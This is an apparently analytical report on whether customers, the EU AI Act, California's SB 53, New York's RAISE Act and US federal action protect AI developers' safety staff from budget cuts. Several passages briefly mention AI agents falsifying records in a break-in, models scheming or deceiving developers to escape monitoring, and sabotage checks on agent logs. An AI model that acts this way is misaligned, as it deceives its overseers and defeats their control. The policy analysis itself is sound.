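Anthropic's change of policy may have mattered little to businesses because the old promise was about future catastrophes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. But according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf also complained that Anthropic had always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the ordinary errors of chatbots. Most business customers would probably share the second complaint. If they could choose how Anthropic spent its safety budget, they might move money away from long-horizon research even when money wasn't tight.

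The evidence that customers respond to capability is stronger. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth mainly to the quality of its models compared with competitors'. Users disliked three versions of Opus in a row, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. The only safety measure in his explanation is the data-retention rule for Fable, which he counts as a reason for the slower growth. This is one commentator's reading of a single quarter.

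Astra had burdensome safeguards too. Before the model's wide release, OpenAI warned that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, and it initially gave only trusted testers access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, as Axios reported. Customers may put up with interruptions from a model that is clearly better than the alternatives. If so, the developer with the best model can keep strict safeguards and still hold on to its customers, while one that has fallen behind will lose more business over false refusals. A developer short of money is more likely to have fallen behind.

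Price matters too. In the June article, Axios quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, calling the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential". He added that some open-source models were just as good. Axios also repeats a consultant's story about a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That would be about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, which makes the story somewhat doubtful. Still, complaints about cost were common enough to worry investors.

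### The Pentagon dispute

In the clearest case of a large customer reacting to a safety policy, the customer wanted fewer restrictions. The US military wanted to use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump responded by telling all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can stop military contractors from using a company's products in their defence work.

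Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and Nolan covers the case up to the autumn. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Anthropic could afford to lose its 2025 contract with the Pentagon, which was worth up to $200m, about 0.6% of the company's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026. The effect on other customers could cost it more. Anthropic warned investors that, whoever won in court, the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The prospectus also mentions possible "political backlash" over the company's position on safety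 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

A defence contractor with no opinion on autonomous weapons might still drop Claude to avoid trouble with the Pentagon, so one powerful buyer's objection to a safety policy can cost an AI company sales across a whole industry. Other customers may have admired the refusal. Anthropic's rapid growth that spring doesn't show which reaction was more common, particularly because the company dropped its promise to pause in the same month as the ban.

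Anthropic's refusal shows that it would give up some revenue for a principle when it had plenty of money. It is little evidence of whether Anthropic would protect a research team, because the restriction required hardly any staff. In a crisis, such a policy would be at risk because of the sales it loses. A developer with $400m in annual revenue might need a $200m contract to avoid bankruptcy, and its managers would find it much harder to refuse the customer's terms.

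### When customers cut their own budgets

PitchBook cautiously estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, meaning that customers who spent $100 one year spent $140 the next, even after subtracting those who left. If that figure fell to 90% in a recession, customers paying $10 billion a year would pay $9 billion the next year instead of $14 billion. PitchBook considers business revenue more secure than consumer revenue because it comes with contracts, but Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly.

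Prices might rise at the same time. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes business use of AI as still partly subsidised and expects stock market investors to push for predictable profits. Customers with smaller budgets would then face higher bills, and more of them might try an open model they can run themselves. Those who switched would have to supply their own safeguards and would no longer help pay for the developer's.

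For instance, a developer might spend $20m a year on defences against hidden instructions, including $2m on audits and certificates. Without them, it would lose customers who bring in $40m of profit, so the spending is worthwhile. If a recession cut those customers' orders by 60%, the profit at stake would fall to $16m, less than the defences cost. If the customers checked only the certificates, the developer could still protect that profit by keeping the $2m of audits and certificates and dismissing most of the engineers.

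Quarterly tests would make that harder to get away with if customers kept reading the results. They might not, because customers that are cutting costs may lay off the people who review their suppliers.

Competition could have the opposite effect. A bank with three developers competing for its contract could demand stricter tests without paying more, especially if it had fewer employees to catch an agent's mistakes. It would use that power to protect its own data and money, and the developers might fund the extra tests by cutting work the bank had never asked about.

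Banks, hospitals and insurers would probably keep demanding safety the longest. Sigman lists them among the organisations that need to show auditors, regulators and customers that they use AI responsibly. A bank can't drop a check that its regulator expects, even in a bad year, so some of the apparent customer demand comes from the law.

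## Whether legal duties protect safety work

Frontier AI developers have had legal safety duties in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. A developer can't cancel a legal duty because sales are poor, so safety work that a statute requires should be harder to cut than work that depends on customers or founders. But these laws mostly require companies to assess risks and publish documents, and let them decide how many people to employ.

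### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the largest fines. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations, counted to measure training compute). Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

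The European Commission enforces these duties, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $33.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. Even a 1% chance of a fine that size would mean an expected loss of about $10m, enough to justify the hypothetical chemical weapons classifier that customers wouldn't pay for.

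Developers can follow a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, signatories agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

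Because the duty covers loss of control, some research on scheming has a legal purpose. A signatory has to find out whether its model would evade human oversight, and it can't do that well with tests the model recognises as tests. But the duty applies to models the company is building or selling now, so a project on controlling systems far more capable than today's would be much harder to defend as compliance.

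The chapter also commits signatories to give the people responsible for systemic risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. California's SB 53 has no similar provision. The commitment might have helped a team such as Superalignment, whose requests for chips OpenAI repeatedly refused, although that team was preparing for models that didn't exist yet. "Appropriate" is also hard to enforce. If a developer halved a 40-person team that studied loss of control and said its models now did the rest of the work, the Commission would have to show that 20 people weren't enough.

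### California and New York

SB 53 works mainly by making companies' own promises enforceable. It requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a crime that a model commits autonomously, or a model that evades control.

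The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what protections it then applies and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When the company releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

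These duties protect dangerous-capability evaluations best, because a company with no evaluations to summarise would have an obvious gap in its report. They protect research on scheming less, because a developer might satisfy the passage on oversight by promising that a second model will check 5% of its agents' logs for sabotage. The duties don't mention interpretability or model welfare.

A company can also lower its own standards. Suppose it has committed in its framework to have a 12-person team spend four weeks testing each new model for sabotage. If money runs short, the company can cut the testing to one week, as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. If it dismisses the team without changing the framework, it breaks the law, but the penalty is at most $1m per violation. If each person costs $1m a year, the dismissals would save $12m a year.

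Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. In the invented classifier example, the company needed an expected penalty of at least $5m, which would take five violations, each certain to draw the maximum fine. The law's ban on misleading statements may deter a large company more, because a state lawsuit would embarrass it and could lead investors to sue too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

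However, outsiders will see only part of what companies report. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027.

The law protects some safety staff more directly: it bars a frontier developer from punishing employees who work on critical safety incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A developer that laid off evaluators would therefore need good records of how it chose them, but the law does not limit how many it can lay off.

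California said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did falsify records, so a stricter regulator might have argued that this exception applied. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California still has to make sure the government is told enough about serious incidents.

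New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened to veto the original bill or replace it entirely with California's law, then settled on a mixture of the two. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that the governor signed amendments to the act in March 2026. They create an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, to handle developers' reports.

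The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer that breaks it will face a penalty of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one, under New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). Developers will also have to pay assessments to the new office, which could make its budget less dependent on tax revenue in a recession.

| Law | Safety work it requires | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Weakness in a downturn |
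|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluating models, reducing systemic risks, reporting incidents, security | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Companies can argue that a smaller team is still adequate |
| California's SB 53 | Following a published framework, summarising risk assessments, reporting incidents | Attorney General | $1m per violation | Companies can rewrite their frameworks, and federal law could override the statute |
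| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Attorney General, with a new office handling reports | $1m, then $3m per later violation | Fines are small next to the savings from closing a team |

Illinois has gone further than either state. Its law is the first to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. An outside auditor might notice that nobody had updated a classifier for a year, which a company could easily leave out of its own summary.

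### Models below the threshold

SB 53's main duties apply only to a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than that. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan's post as saying that many models used "considerably less", and reports a later clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

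The clarification matters because SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material changes along with the original training run. By that count, most of the year's Claude models were not frontier models, so Anthropic had no duty under the law to publish risk assessments for them or to report critical incidents involving them. Developers of smaller models are only "encouraged" to report.

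Anthropic may still be covered. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guessed that Mythos and Fable had crossed it, and probably Opus 5.5 too. If so, Anthropic has to keep a framework for its strongest models, and the people who test them have some legal protection as whistleblowers. That protection would also extend to risks from Anthropic's smaller models, because that part of the statute covers foundation models of any size.

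If no Anthropic model had crossed the threshold, the company would have no duties under these California rules, despite earning $16.8 billion in a single quarter. The law's revenue test wouldn't change that, because it only separates large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, from small ones. A start-up that had raised $5 billion but sold almost nothing could train an enormous model and still count as small. It would have to report incidents, but it wouldn't need a framework or face the law's civil penalties.

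The way the statute adds up compute can also produce odd results. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. If it improves that model with another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model. If it instead trains an equally good replacement from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations, the count starts again and the replacement is not a frontier model.

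Better training methods make any fixed threshold less useful. If an ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to reach this year, and the requirement falls by two-thirds every year, a developer could reach it after one year without exceeding California's threshold. The requirement would fall below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, after a little over three years. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk, while California has no such power under SB 53.

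A developer short of money would probably train its new models with less compute. More models could then fall below the compute threshold at which the law applies, just when the developer is looking for safety staff to cut.

Researchers had worried more about thresholds catching too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected similarly to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold would burden smaller developers and that leading models use about 100 times as much compute.

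Kaplan's statement weakens the second half of that argument, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks has a better point about small developers, but Congress could deal with it by adding a revenue test.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute only to pick out models for closer inspection, and urged regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. New York gave its regulators power to make rules themselves (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026), so they may be able to react faster.

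### Federal policy

US federal law requires very little safety work. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. The White House had briefly explored a formal pre-release review after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

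The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These tests could reveal that a developer had neglected its own evaluations. They could also give developers an excuse to employ fewer evaluators, since the government would do part of the work for free.

That June, the export controls on Fable and Mythos showed that officials could block a model without any AI safety statute. A developer that has lost access to its market for 18 days has a strong reason to keep people who can repair a classifier quickly. But it can't tell in advance what the government will object to, so it would struggle to estimate how many it needs.

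The Trump administration has tried to remove state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws. Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a single act of Congress could end its protection.

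A federal law could also be stronger than the laws it replaced. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill written by Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a proposal to block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The power to block a release would protect evaluators far better than a $1m fine, because delaying a major model could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars.

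### Investigations and lawsuits

Companies can also face legal trouble under laws that aren't specific to AI. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month; Florida had sued it in June. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, particularly for children. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

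These cases give developers a reason to keep chatbot safeguards such as age checks and better responses to users who mention suicide. These safeguards are product-linked, but paying customers may not have asked for them, and the families of people who were harmed can also sue. If a company cut the relevant team while facing such claims, the plaintiffs could use the cut as evidence against it.

The same legal pressure helps long-horizon research much less. Nobody has yet lost a child to a model that schemes against its developer, so nobody can bring that case. Legal pressure may even discourage research on deceptive models, because its findings can create liability. Damages can also reduce the money available for research. If a developer with $300m left for safety had to pay a $100m settlement from that budget, it would probably keep the safeguards the court was watching and cut long-horizon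 research.

### Compliance staff at banks and social networks

Banks are the most encouraging precedent. After the 2008 crisis and heavy fines for misconduct, they hired compliance staff while cutting other jobs. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders that the bank would add about 13,000 compliance and control staff between 2012 and the end of 2014. Over roughly the same period, its total workforce fell from about 260,000 to about 241,000.

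JPMorgan was profitable for most of that time, so it could afford the new staff. It was also under orders from regulators who had inspectors inside the bank and could restrict its business. California's Attorney General has no comparable way to check how many people at OpenAI work on scheming.

A company can keep a legally required programme but underfund it, as TD Bank did. In 2024 the bank pleaded guilty in the United States to crimes connected with money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The Justice Department said the bank had limited its compliance budget under a policy known internally as the "flat cost paradigm". The bank left its automatic monitoring largely unchanged from 2014 to 2022, and for several years it did not monitor 92% of its transactions by volume.

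Regulators might likewise take years to notice a neglected misuse classifier. TD Bank did this while its profits were growing and it faced possible penalties far above any in SB 53.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to disclose how many people moderate their content. X's reports showed that it had cut its moderators by almost 20% between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, and had reduced the number of EU languages they covered from eleven to seven. Within weeks, the European Commission demanded an explanation. In December 2025 it fined X €120m, but for other failings, such as misleading verification badges.

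Disclosure didn't save those moderators' jobs, but it let the public see the cut much sooner. No AI safety law described here requires developers to publish a similar count of their safety staff. Such a count would make it much easier to find out whether developers cut research to protect safeguards.

### Paperwork and political pressure

Legal duties could even speed up cuts to research. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for 300 safety staff, 100 of whom do long-horizon research, and a new law requires 15 people to write reports and answer regulators. Managers can't move those 15 from the evaluations the law requires, so they may take them from long-horizon research, which would lose 15% of its staff.

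SB 53 probably costs the leading developers less than that, because they had published frameworks before the law required them and the statute accepts a system card in place of a separate report. Some of the reporting also depends on real work, because a company can't honestly summarise a test it never ran. The greater danger is that a finance department treats the legal minimum as the right amount. Once a lawyer has confirmed that one week of testing satisfies the framework, the head of the team will find it harder to argue for four weeks.

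Governments may also relax the rules to help a struggling industry, as they made large concessions even while it was booming. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Legislators then added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 but removed them before it passed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how the bill lost safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied. New York's original act, preserved in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), had penalties of up to $10m, ten times the present maximum for a first violation.

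Europe has shown the same tendency. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. The delay would not cover the duties for models with systemic risk, but the proposal showed that complaints about compliance costs could change the timetable.

A crash would not necessarily make governments more lenient, though. The US Congress tightened bank regulation in 2010, when many banks were still weak, and loosened it for mid-sized banks in 2018, when the economy was strong. Voters blamed the banks for the financial crisis, so legislators in 2010 had little to gain from leniency. If AI companies merely lost their investors' money, the public might not connect the losses with safety. Leicht's worry about experts losing credibility would then apply, and companies could argue that the rules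 were protecting people from a technology that had disappointed everyone. A crash that followed a serious attack by AI agents would probably lead to stricter rules.

On 7 December 2026, California legislator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which proposes stricter rules. The bill would set minimum spending on safety and security and limit how much compute developers could use for AI research and development, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects "some very good objections" to its main provisions.

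A spending minimum would address the weakness of laws that require only documents, but its effect on research would depend on what counted as safety spending. A developer could meet a $500m minimum by relabelling the training that makes its model follow instructions as safety work, and still close its interpretability team. To protect that team, the law would need a separate minimum for long-horizon research and an auditor who could distinguish that research from other work.
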